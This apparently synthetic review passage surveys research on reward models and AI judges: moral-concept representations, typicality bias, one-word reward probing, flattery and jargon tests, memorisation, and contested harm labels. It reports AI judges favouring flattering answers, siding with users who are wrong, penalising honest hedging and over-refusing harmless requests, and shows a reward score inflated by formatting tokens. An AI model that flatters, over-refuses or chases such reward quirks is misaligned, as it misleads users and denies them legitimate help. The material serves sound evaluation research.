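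The study found no evidence that care and fairness form a separate group from concerns such as loyalty and authority, as moral foundations theory predicts, but the test could hardly have provided any. Six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted division would have a one in ten chance of fitting best by luck. The results for dilemmas were more informative. The direction for a conflict between two concerns was partly a combination of the directions for those concerns, 2.7 times as much as for mismatched pairs. Most of it was specific to the conflict, however, so a judge that treated a dilemma as the sum of its parts would miss most of what the network represents about it.

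### When different kinds of goodness overlap

People can recognise a beautifully written lie as both well written and dishonest. Some language models, however, conflate moral goodness with grammatical goodness, a problem known as value entanglement. Such a model might rate a perfectly grammatical sentence as worse English because it describes something cruel.

Related work has found one dominant dimension behind many evaluative judgments across a range of language models. It encodes both how good something is and how far the model treats a claim as true. This is a stronger form of the overlap found with the moral probes. The car seller's answer is true, so a network that represents truth and goodness along the same dimension would place it closer to the good end than his intentions deserve. A scoring head that relied on this dimension would detect false statements well but often miss misleading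 ones.

Despite the entanglement, the head can produce a correct score if the network also has a separate feature for the intent to deceive and the head learns to use it. Whether it learns this depends on the training comparisons. If annotators mostly see true answers beside false ones, the shared dimension predicts their choices well enough, and few comparisons train the head to distinguish a misleading truth from a straightforward one.

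### How the methods produce the disagreement

Yu and colleagues find that language models represent moral concerns well, while Li and colleagues find that similar kinds of model represent moral categories poorly. The two results concern different contrasts. "Care" in moral foundations theory covers both kindness and cruelty because it names a topic of moral concern. Posts about care mention suffering and illness, while posts about authority mention bosses and police, so a network can separate them largely by subject matter. Opposed moral categories share their subject matter. "He visited his sick mother" and "He refused to visit his sick mother" both concern care and use nearly the same words, but deserve opposite verdicts. A network could easily do well at separating moral concerns and still do badly at separating opposed moral categories.

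The measures also differ in how much unrelated variation they exclude. A probe or a difference of averages picks out the one direction that best separates two labelled groups and ignores everything else. Overall similarity also reflects topic, length, formality and other features. Moral content might account for only a small share of the variation between sentences. A probe could then find it easily even though it hardly affects which sentences are close together, just as the first number in the bird example was informative and the cosine was not.

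Separation between categories is also not evidence of order within them. Suppose people rank three harmful acts from most to least typical, and a direction gives them scores of 10, 12 and 11, in that order, and gives three harmless acts scores of 1, 2 and 3. The direction separates the categories perfectly, but its rank correlation with typicality among the harmful acts is −0.5. Shani and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern with everyday categories. The strongest results for moral foundations are about separation, and only the studies by Li and his co-authors directly tested typicality within moral categories.

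Both kinds of measurement are relevant to a reward model. Probes show what the scoring head could use with the right training data, but overall similarity has more influence on what the head learns from a limited set of comparisons. If a developer trains only the head, irrelevant features that differ at random between chosen and rejected responses tend to cancel out over many pairs. A feature that usually accompanies the better response, such as politeness, doesn't cancel out, so the head will reward it along with honesty.

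### Whether human-like similarity helps in learning values

This matters only if human-like representations affect what a system learns. In 2024, researchers tested whether they do using a standard problem, the multi-armed bandit. An agent repeatedly chooses from a set of actions, receives a reward for each choice, and has to find good actions without knowing the rewards in advance. In this version, the reward reflected how morally acceptable the action was. The agent could use its representation of the actions to guess an untried action's value from the values of similar ones.

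A small example shows why the representation matters. Suppose an agent has tried full disclosure, with a reward of 1, and a flat lie, with a reward of −1. It now considers a misleading truth, and predicts its reward as the average of the two known rewards, weighted by similarity. If it represents the misleading truth as having a similarity of 0.8 to the lie and 0.2 to full disclosure, it predicts

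0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6,

and avoids the action. With the two similarities swapped, it predicts 0.6 and tries to mislead someone. It can correct its mistake only after making it.

In simulations with artificial data, how closely the agents' representations matched the structure of their environment limited how well they learned. The researchers then repeated the experiment with written descriptions of actions, human value judgments, and similarity judgments from people and several language models. Representations closer to people's helped agents generalise to new actions and avoid bad ones while learning. The researchers started with morality, then extended the result to ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

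This supports the idea behind Li and colleagues' representation training, though the two experiments measured different benefits. The bandit agents learned values faster and more safely from correct rewards, while the retrained language models resisted adversarial prompts. A reward model is more like the bandit agents, because it has to use a limited number of human judgments to predict verdicts on responses it has never seen.

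However, the bandit agent receives a reward for the action it chose, so it can eventually correct a poor guess. A reward model normally gets no such correction after training. If it scores the seller's answer too highly because the answer resembles full disclosure, the model trained on its scores receives that inflated score as its reward.

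## Controlled tests of what reward models score highest

Researchers can test what a reward model rewards by changing one thing about a response and comparing the two scores. This measures the score that developers use, though it doesn't show how the network arranges concepts internally. It can also detect a reward model scoring a typical answer above a correct one, which may happen when the model has learned what good answers usually look like.

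### Typical but wrong pictures

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested for this mistake with pictures in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. They studied the automatic judges that developers of image generators use to score how well a picture fits a written prompt. Their test set, PROTOBIAS, consists of pairs of pictures in which the more typical one is always wrong. Suppose the prompt describes a bird on a rock with a tree stump behind it. One picture shows a penguin with the stump behind it, and the other shows a robin with the stump in front. Either bird fits the prompt, but only the penguin picture has the stump in the right place.

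Language models wrote the prompts and the two descriptions for each pair, and other language models discarded faulty sets, leaving 8,225. Three image generators then made pictures from the descriptions. Two other models rated each picture against its own description, and Roy and colleagues kept a pair only if both raters gave both pictures at least 8 out of 10. The raters never compared the two pictures, so this filter did not predetermine the result. The final set has 45,400 pairs showing animals, objects or people. In the pairs showing people, "typical" means matching a social stereotype, for example about which nationalities are wealthy.

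The researchers also checked for other explanations. A person who rated 900 of the pictures disagreed with the filter's decision to keep or discard them 14% of the time, so some faulty pictures probably remain. Correct and wrong pictures had almost identical quality scores on one automatic measure, at 76.3 and 76.2. Six people also judged 900 pairs from the test set and were told to ignore how common or attractive a picture was. The table shows how often each judge preferred the correct picture in these pairs.

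| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore (compares embeddings of text and picture) | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore (reward model) | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 (reward model) | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward (reward model) | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 (prompted judge) | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ProtoScore (trained on PROTOBIAS) | 95% | 91% | 98% |

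A model whose scores depended on neither typicality nor the stump would be right about half the time. PickScore, which was trained on people's choices between pictures, is right only about a third of the time, so something about the typical pictures must raise its scores. ImageReward's results are harder to interpret because its scores may depend on neither the bird nor the stump, or higher scores for robins may cancel out the effect of the stump. Pairs of pictures with the same penguin and only the stump moved would separate these explanations.

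The figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, probably understate how well it did. It rated each picture separately on a four-point scale, and Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures. Its accuracy was 56%, but the other 44% of pairs may include ties as well as pairs where it preferred the wrong picture.

It is also unclear whether typicality itself raises the reward models' scores. The researchers chose the typical animals for their familiarity, and some pairs match a cockroach or a mosquito with a cat or a dog. A model trained on people's preferences might score the cat higher because people like cats, and Rosch warned her students not to confuse liking with typicality. Cats also appear in far more photographs. Liking is a less plausible explanation for the object pairs, which include a bean bag and a chair, yet PickScore does equally badly on them. Frequency in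 the training data could still explain the results for all three groups.

### Why the trained fix agreed so weakly with people

Roy and colleagues trained their own judge, ProtoScore, on 12,000 pairs from PROTOBIAS. It started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model that had scored 27% to 38% as a prompted judge. After training, it chose the correct picture more often than people did. Yet its agreement with the human majority was weak on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

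κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa between ProtoScore and the human majority was 0.18 for animals, 0.23 for people and 0.18 for objects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These values are low partly because two raters who are both usually right would often agree by chance. If ProtoScore is right on 95% of animal pairs and the human majority on 91%, they would agree on 87% by chance (0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.09). A kappa of 0.18 then corresponds to about 89% agreement, which is about seven more of the 300 animal pairs than chance would give.

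For the objects, the human majority did not choose the officially correct picture in about 54 of 300 pairs, while ProtoScore failed to choose it in only about 6. ProtoScore therefore matched the answer key in at least about 48 pairs where the human majority did not. Even if all 6 of its failures had been on pairs that people also got wrong by the key, kappa could hardly have been higher. ProtoScore was trained on the answer key, not on human choices, and it reproduced the key where a picture was ambiguous or badly drawn.

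ProtoScore may have relied on a shortcut. In every training pair, the correct picture shows the less typical item, so a judge that always preferred penguins to robins would get every pair right without looking at the rest of the picture. The test pairs use different prompts but draw on the same list of typical and untypical items. On Winoground, a separate test of matching captions to pictures, ProtoScore got all the matches right for 64% of examples, compared with 46% for the best alternative. This suggests that it can do more than prefer less typical items. But without the original Qwen model's result on Winoground, we can't tell how much of this ability came from the training.

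PROTOBIAS bears only indirectly on honesty and harm. It can set typicality against correctness in pictures because psychologists have already measured which birds and furniture people find typical. The same test would be hard to build for lies. The PROTOBIAS results show that training on human preferences doesn't by itself teach a judge to separate typicality from correctness. The pairs showing people include attributes such as morality and civility, but they test stereotypes about who is moral, not which acts are moral.

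An equivalent test for honesty would pair an honest answer in an unusual form with a misleading answer in a conventional one. The car seller's honest answer might be "Wall. Last owner. New front end," and his misleading one a polite, well-organised reply that leaves out the crash. A reward model that preferred the misleading reply would be making a mistake similar to PickScore's. The results on pictures make this mistake seem plausible for text too, but only tests on text can show whether reward models make it.

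### Every possible one-word answer

When answers are very short, researchers can score every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

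Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. A 2-billion-parameter model put "love", "wonder", "hope" and the obscure word "sonder" near the top, and its lowest scores went largely to violent words and slurs. A 3-billion-parameter model put "freedom" first and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models learned to mark down these words because they appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe.

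To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The researchers changed the question slightly to allow for longer answers, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.29 between a reward model and people, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78%.

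The models agreed with people somewhat more on the 100 items people ranked highest (0.19) than on the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). People ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" was about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st in the models' ranking. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher.

These correlations probably understate the agreement on values. Visitors to one website are not a representative sample, and they saw images and could interpret "rank higher" as they liked. Some items had only six comparisons. We don't know how well one group of visitors would predict another, so we don't know the highest correlation a model could have reached. Choosing "the greatest thing ever" also means choosing an ideal, not a typical member of a category. The large drops for particular groups of people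 are harder to attribute to these limitations, because no sensible reading of the question would produce them.

When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, so the models respond to the question and don't simply reward pleasant words. However, many tokens scored poorly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both, so the two sets of scores were not exact opposites.

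The models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive the words were, this effect was still significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from the underlying language model, which learned to predict common words. Reward models built on the same language model also ranked tokens slightly more alike than their benchmark performance would predict. Both findings are consistent with the idea that a reward model inherits much of its structure from before preference training.

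An exhaustive search is impossible for answers longer than one token, but an algorithm can raise the score by swapping tokens one at a time. For the 2-billion-parameter model and the original question, the best single token scored about 4.6. The algorithm found that "LIFE", with a full stop and the asterisks used for bold type, scored 9.4. This answer is in the high-reward tail, and its advantage comes from formatting rather than from a borderline judgment about value.

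### Rewriting one feature at a time

Longer responses allow tests of more familiar faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The two rewrites formed a pair, so that the marks of rewriting would cancel out. The researchers collected 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

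They tested three prompted judges and four reward models trained on the same public collection of preferences. The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. People mostly agreed with the reward models on lists. The models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, and in 39.4% of pairs across all features. The prompted judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

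Some of this conflict is unavoidable. If people are evenly split on a pair, the majority vote of three people is close to random, so even an ideal judge would disagree with it half the time.

The preference rates also ignore how much higher the preferred answer scores. In the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. If nothing else differed, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. A model that had learned exactly this gap would still score the jargon version higher in every pair that differed only in jargon. A high preference rate therefore shows which answer a developer would get by always keeping the higher-scoring one, but not that the model has exaggerated the pattern in its data.

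Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the reward models extra training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as the worse one. The models' rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the extra training made them favour the features too little.

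Developers seem to have overcorrected for length in a similar way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, chose correctly much more often when the correct answer was long. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. These models did worse when the correct answer was long, and sometimes preferred the short wrong answer.

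Fein and colleagues' tests of hedging come closer to testing honesty, since someone who admits being unsure is more honest than someone who states a guess as fact. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without this warning to the same answer with it, when ideally they would prefer the reverse. When the warning came before a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, because they often preferred an incorrect answer stated directly.

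The reward models also favoured answers that agreed with users who were wrong. The researchers selected questions on which a model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best model then favoured agreeing with the user in 24% of cases, and the worst, the DeBERTa model, did so in 63%. A recent model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%, so newer models are not always much better. This is a serious failure because the models had identified the right answer before the suggestion was added.

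Some of these faults were easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues used a difference of averages, as in the work on moral concerns, to find a direction for hedging in a network's activations. They removed that direction before the scoring head computed its score. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and the same method worked for length. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell by less than one percentage point. The method failed for agreement with the user, because removing the direction also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, so the network may not separate flattery from correctness well enough for removing one direction to work.

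The researchers also tested whether reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they measured how probable the text was under one language model compared with several others. These measures correlated only weakly with the rewards, at about 0.1 on average, but for some combinations the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative. Squaring these larger correlations suggests that style could account for 4% to 16% of the variation in a reward model's rankings. Unlike in the other tests, the researchers did not rewrite the responses, so part of the correlation could reflect real differences in quality between models.

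All these tests are designed to find faults, so they don't measure how much weight reward models give to the values they are meant to learn. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) estimated this in *SEAL* for an older DeBERTa model trained on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features and calculated how much each feature added to the score. Other things being equal, harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, while eloquence added only 0.81. Before training on this dataset, the model had scored harmless texts slightly lower than harmful ones.

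The model had therefore learned something about harm, or at least about what GPT-4 Turbo labels as harm, but it still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels often went against the human choice in those same pairs, which suggests that many of the pairs were ambiguous or mislabelled. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone increased the disagreement.

### Familiar wording

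The preference for common words that Christian and colleagues found may partly come from annotators. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. The paper calls this typicality bias and uses it to explain why trained language models often lack variety. For example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke every time.

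Their argument starts by splitting the reward for a response y into two parts:

r(y) = true quality(y) + a · log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of the response under the base model, the language model before preference training, and a measures how much annotators favour probable text. Developers then train the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength b for departing from the base model.

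Let q(y) be the probability of the response after training. Suppose training shifts a little probability from response z to response y. The expected reward changes in proportion to r(y) − r(z), and the penalty changes in proportion to b · [log(q(y)/p(y)) − log(q(z)/p(z))]. At the best possible q, these two changes must be equal, since otherwise a further shift would help. Rearranging gives

log(q(y)/q(z)) = log(p(y)/p(z)) + [r(y) − r(z)] / b.

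If y and z have the same true quality, their rewards differ only by a · log(p(y)/p(z)), so

q(y)/q(z) = [p(y)/p(z)]^(1 + a/b).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the power is 1 + 5 = 6. A response that was twice as probable as another before training becomes 2⁶ = 64 times as probable afterwards. When many answers are equally good, even a mild preference for familiar text can decide which one the model gives. This happens even if the reward model predicts annotators' choices perfectly, because those choices are themselves biased.

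The same formula shows how the bias can favor a lie over an honest answer. Suppose a base model gives the car seller's lie, "No, never," 100 times the probability of a full account of the previous owner and the wall. With a = 0.5, the bias adds 0.5 × ln(100), or 2.3 points, to the lie's advantage. After training, the full account is more probable than the lie only if its true quality is at least 2.8 points higher. Without the bias, 0.46 points would be enough.

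The relevant property here is textual typicality, which differs from category typicality. A penguin is an atypical bird, but "Penguins are birds" is a familiar sentence. The seller's full account is a very clear case of honesty, but its wording is unfamiliar. A reward model could match the human gradient for honesty exactly and still add a bonus for familiar wording, so finding such a bonus doesn't show that the model represents honesty wrongly.

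Zhang and colleagues estimated a from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The response that was more probable under the base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimate of a was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model was used. When the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above, a response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

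According to the appendix to *Verbalized Sampling*, these estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. The estimates therefore need to be converted before they are used in the formula. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the total is 200 times the average, so the matching value of a is about 0.57/200, or 0.003. With b = 0.1, the power is only 1.03. For a one-token answer, such as the name of a US state, the two measures are the same and the power would be 6.7. The measured bias could therefore drastically reduce variety in very short answers while having little effect on the relative odds of long ones.

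The estimated preference for probable text may also partly reflect real differences in quality. Answers matched for correctness can still differ in clarity or relevance, and a good language model probably assigns higher probability to clear, relevant answers. The evidence that reward models prefer probable text is good, but it is less certain how much of that preference is bias.

Preference training also need not always make models less varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people on how often two answers match. On survey questions, three of the four models tested typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people. On programming problems, some models were more varied than people. Training on more human answers brought the models closer to the human level, whether they had varied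 too little or too much. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, since copying human answers involves no reward, but it does show that lack of variety has other causes and that the right data can correct it.

### What reward models memorise

If a reward model has learned general rules about good answers, removing one pair from its training data should hardly change its verdict on that pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested this by training the same small reward model 25 times. They held out each pair in 5 of the runs and included it in the other 20. Their measure of memorisation is

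memorisation = P(correct when the pair was in training) − P(correct when it was held out).

If a model gives the annotator's choice a 90% chance after training on a pair, but 40% without training on it, that pair has a memorisation score of 0.5. Most of the about 195,000 pairs across two datasets had low scores, because the model usually got them right whether or not it had trained on them.

The pairs with high scores were often exceptions to simple rules. The models had learned to favour long answers and answers that did what the user asked. They applied these rules to new pairs, but had to memorise the cases in which a person had preferred a short answer or a refusal. In one dataset, the responses came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of particular ones, so they had to memorise the pairs in which a usually unpopular model had won.

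This fits a mixture of general rules and remembered exceptions better than it fits an exemplar account, though it looks a little like both. A pure exemplar model would have no rule about length to make exceptions to, although it could behave as if it had one if most of its stored examples favoured long answers.

A positive memorisation score can't show whether a model relies on exemplars or a prototype, because any kind of model that learns from examples can have one. In the earlier example of six remembered statements, the exemplar model gave the misleading truth a 59% chance of being a lie if it had stored that case and 24% if it had not, for a memorisation score of 0.35. The prototype model gave 50% and 34%, for a score of 0.16. A more telling test would be to check whether leaving out a pair changes only the scores of its close neighbours, as suggested earlier. Verhoeven and colleagues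 measured each pair's effect on its own score, not on its neighbours' scores.

They also held out all of a person's pairs together, so the model couldn't learn that person's tastes from the remaining pairs. But this means that the "memorisation" they measured includes whatever the model learned from the same person's other choices, and some of it may be ordinary generalisation between similar cases.

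Most surprisingly, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the models memorised easy pairs, in which people had strongly preferred one response, more than difficult ones. They consider this a waste of the models' capacity, since memorising the subtle cases would be more useful. For one of the two datasets, however, training used the strength of each person's preference directly, which pushed the model towards larger score gaps on these easy pairs. The same pattern appeared in the other dataset, where training did not use preference strength, and this makes the finding more credible.

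In the dataset with 21 language models, the reward models tended to be only moderately accurate on pairs about politically charged topics, whether or not they had trained on those pairs. People disagree about which answer to such questions is better, so one person's choice is a poor predictor of another's.

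## Borderline cases judged by people and by learned judges

A judge that matches people on clear cases can score well on average even if it fails on contested ones. If people agree about nine cases in ten, and a judge matches them on all of those but guesses between two labels on the rest, it agrees with the majority 95% of the time. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) report in *Confidently Deceptive* that their judge of deception matched human labels with an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive responses, where 1 is perfect. That score does not show whether the judge's errors fall on clear cases or contested ones. To learn how a judge handles borderline cases, researchers need items that people disagree about and a record of how many people chose each label.

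### Which harms matter, and how much

A judge can disagree with people about a hateful comment because it responds to the wrong things, or because it responds to the right things too strongly or too weakly. Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, tried to separate these errors in 40 language models prompted as judges. The models scored 3,032 social media comments from −5 (strongly harmful to the group the comment was about) to +5 (strongly supportive). Human annotators had already rated the same comments for severity.

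Chun placed every comment on six axes, one for each moral concern in a revised version of moral foundations theory. For each of 50 target categories, Chun then estimated how strongly each axis predicted the human ratings, which gives six weights, R, and how strongly it figured in a judge's scores, which gives six more, C. Two measures compare these lists:

orientation = ½ × [1 + cos(R, C)]

calibration error = √{[(C1 − R1)² + … + (C6 − R6)²] / 6}

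Orientation is 1 when the judge gives the concerns the same relative weights as people do, whatever their overall strength. Calibration error is 0 only when every weight matches. Suppose there were just two concerns, cruelty and impurity, and people gave them weights of 0.6 and 0.2. A judge with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 has an orientation of 1 and a calibration error of 0.22, because its weights are in the same proportion as people's but half as large. A judge with weights of 0.2 and 0.6 has an orientation of 0.8 and a calibration error of 0.40.

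Chun found the smallest differences between judges and people where orientation was high and calibration error was low. Calibration error also fell as orientation rose, by about 0.13 per 0.1 rise in orientation for individual human annotators (slope −1.32) and 0.03 for the models (slope −0.27). In the poster, Chun proposes, as a hypothesis for further testing, that people learn what to care about and how strongly to react together, while models learn moral concepts in pretraining and the strength of their reactions later. A model could then do well on one and poorly on the other.

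The shallower slope for models is weak evidence that orientation and calibration error are more separable in models than in people, because the slope also depends on the size of the weights. The second judge in the example has weights as large overall as people's, so its calibration error comes from their direction. But if we halve all the weights in the example, that judge's orientation stays at 0.8 while its calibration error falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The slope for models may therefore be shallower simply because their weights are smaller or less noisy than those of individual annotators. Orientation also accounts for more of the variation in calibration error among models (76%) than among people (56%), and we would expect the opposite if the two were more separable in models.

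Chun also found that of the 13 judges that looked well aligned in their typical category, 12 had at least one category with a low calibration error and the wrong orientation. This could happen even if such failures were rare. A judge with an independent 5% chance of failing this way in each of 50 categories would have a 92% chance of at least one failure. But the closed models' failures clustered in political categories, which chance alone would not explain.

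The distinction is still useful. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that models keep nearly the same moral priorities across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but judge more leniently in Chinese. A developer could correct a uniform difference in strength by rescaling the scores, but this would not help a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) found signs of this problem in 500 moral cases. Models often gave the same verdict as the human majority but put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping when they explained it.

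People can also rank harms in the same order but differ in how severely they rate them. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) asked four annotators with experience of disability to rate how harmful 175 prompts about disability were. The annotators ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), yet their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale.

### Labels near the boundary of harm

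In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built AIMS, a dataset of prompts that are difficult to classify as safe or harmful. They trained an ensemble of safety classifiers on part of an existing collection and kept prompts from the rest that the ensemble gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Annotators described what the user was trying to achieve and gave each prompt one of four grades, from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful". The dataset has 1,275 prompts, of which 225 have more than one annotation.

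When annotators disagreed, they usually chose adjacent grades on the same side of the boundary between safe and harmful. After the researchers reduced the four grades to two, Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.55, which would mean they agreed on about 78% of the prompts if half were harmful. Kappa would have been about 0 if people had been as undecided as the classifiers and had split evenly on every prompt. So some of the prompts that were borderline for the classifiers were also borderline for people, but many were not.

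Selecting prompts this way also leaves out a judge's confident mistakes. If a classifier wrongly treats a contested prompt as a clear case, giving it a 99% chance of being harmless, AIMS would not include that prompt. The new human labels in the dataset matched the original ones for only 72% of prompts, which does show that existing labels near the boundary are unreliable.

Kim and colleagues found even less agreement about responses. Two of their four annotators labelled each of 525 responses as harmful or safe, and kappa averaged 0.31. For responses that might express pity, it was 0.09, barely better than chance. A fifth person then settled the 143 disputed cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. The final data contain about 124 harmful responses, so almost half of the "harmful" labels come from cases on which two knowledgeable people disagreed. Training a classifier on those labels would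 give it no information about which cases were disputed.

### Detailed definitions and unanimous labels

One response to such disagreement is to define the category more precisely. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote a long rule document for each of three kinds of harm. The harassment document has over 300 lines, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples. They gave the same documents to human annotators and three language models from different developers. The table shows how often three raters were not unanimous about a user's intent in 392 conversations.

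| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 | Approximate difference in the 392 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 2 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 85 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 4 |

The models' advantage is large only for non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs. Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which the majority of annotators and the majority of models disagreed, and found two common errors by annotators. Some filed a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, and forgot that it could belong to both. Others flagged alarming content that the rules excluded, such as a death threat with no identifiable target.

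The first error is a clerical mistake, and removing it is an improvement. The second is harder to assess. Someone who finds a death threat harmful even though it names nobody may be correctly applying the ordinary concept of harm instead of the document. The models' greater agreement then shows that they follow the document more closely, not that they judge harm better.

Whether a developer should want unanimity depends on what the labels are for. A speed limit of 50 makes driving at 51 a violation, although nobody thinks 51 is a much better example of dangerous driving than 49. Companies that have to block or allow content need rules like this and judges that apply them consistently. But if a developer uses the same labels to train a reward model for harmlessness, the model learns that content the rule barely allows is as harmless as content that is clearly safe.

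The models may also agree for reasons other than the quality of the definition. Berlin and Swanda improved their documents by finding cases on which models disagreed and adding rulings to settle them. They tested the revised documents on different conversations, so the agreement was not simply due to memorised answers, but the procedure still selects for wording that models interpret alike. Models trained on similar text may also share misconceptions. In the earlier tests of one-word answers, reward models agreed with one another far more than they agreed with people.

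A developer can store both a precise rule's verdict on a piece of content and the share of people who would call it harmful. This keeps the benefits of the rule without losing the gradation in human judgments. A moderation system could use the verdict, and a reward model could train on the share.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. A learned judge makes the corresponding error when it decides whether a request is harmful by its alarming words instead of the user's purpose. A reward model that makes this error will score a refusal above a useful answer, and the model trained on its scores will learn to refuse.

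In Berlin and Swanda's comparison, models given paragraph-long definitions wrongly flagged fiction about nobody real, hostility towards an AI system, breaches of civil regulations, and security questions that have both good and bad uses. The longer documents exclude all of these. In a large sample of real conversations, using them reduced disagreement between the leading models from as many as 66 conversations per 1,000 to fewer than 3. Some human annotators also overreacted to alarming content, so a judge trained on hurried human labels could learn to over-refuse.

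Ferrao and colleagues tried to correct the error by training classifiers to state the user's intent before giving a verdict. Their tests included XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that contain alarming words with harmful counterparts. Across five benchmarks, classifiers that also earned a reward for describing the intent accurately did best on average. In their error analysis, training on intent corrected some refusals triggered by keywords and some failures to catch harmful requests hidden in cover stories.

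They measured success by the F1 score for harmful prompts, which does not measure over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a classifier rejects. Suppose a classifier catches all 100 harmful prompts in a test and wrongly flags 25 harmless ones. Its F1 score is 0.89 whether the test had 50 harmless prompts or 5,000, but it rejects half of the harmless prompts in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

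A harmless request can also get a harmful response, so a judge of harm has to assess the two separately. In DisaBench, about 14% of ordinary, well-meant prompts led to harmful responses. A blind person who asks how to cook an egg should get an answer, but not one that involves touching the hot pan.

### White lies, omissions and misleading truths

No published experiment appears to have tested a reward model or an AI judge on Coleman and Kay's eight stories. Such a test would show how much weight the judge gives each of the three elements of a lie. English speakers gave the most weight to the speaker's disbelief and Indonesian speakers to actual falsity, so the test would also show which group the judge resembles more. Researchers would need new stories with the same structure, since a language model's training data may include the originals and people's answers to them.

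*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that when a Mistral model judged whether texts were deceptive, its explanations mostly concerned factual accuracy and rarely mentioned the writer's intent. It tended to accept a statement as truthful if the statement was logical and matched the facts. A judge of this kind would give falsity the most weight, as Indonesian speakers did, and would accept the car seller's answer as truthful. But a model's explanation may not show what produced its verdict, so testing this requires cases in which factual accuracy and intent vary independently.

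Some models reproduce subtle features of people's judgments about deception. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated an experiment by Sommers on whether someone who agrees because of a lie has consented. People see more consent when the lie concerns a term that matters to the victim than when it concerns the basic nature of the agreement, even though they say the first kind of lie would matter more to them as victims. This pattern conflicts with legal doctrine, yet seven of eight models showed it. The models may have learned it from ordinary language or from descriptions of Sommers's results.

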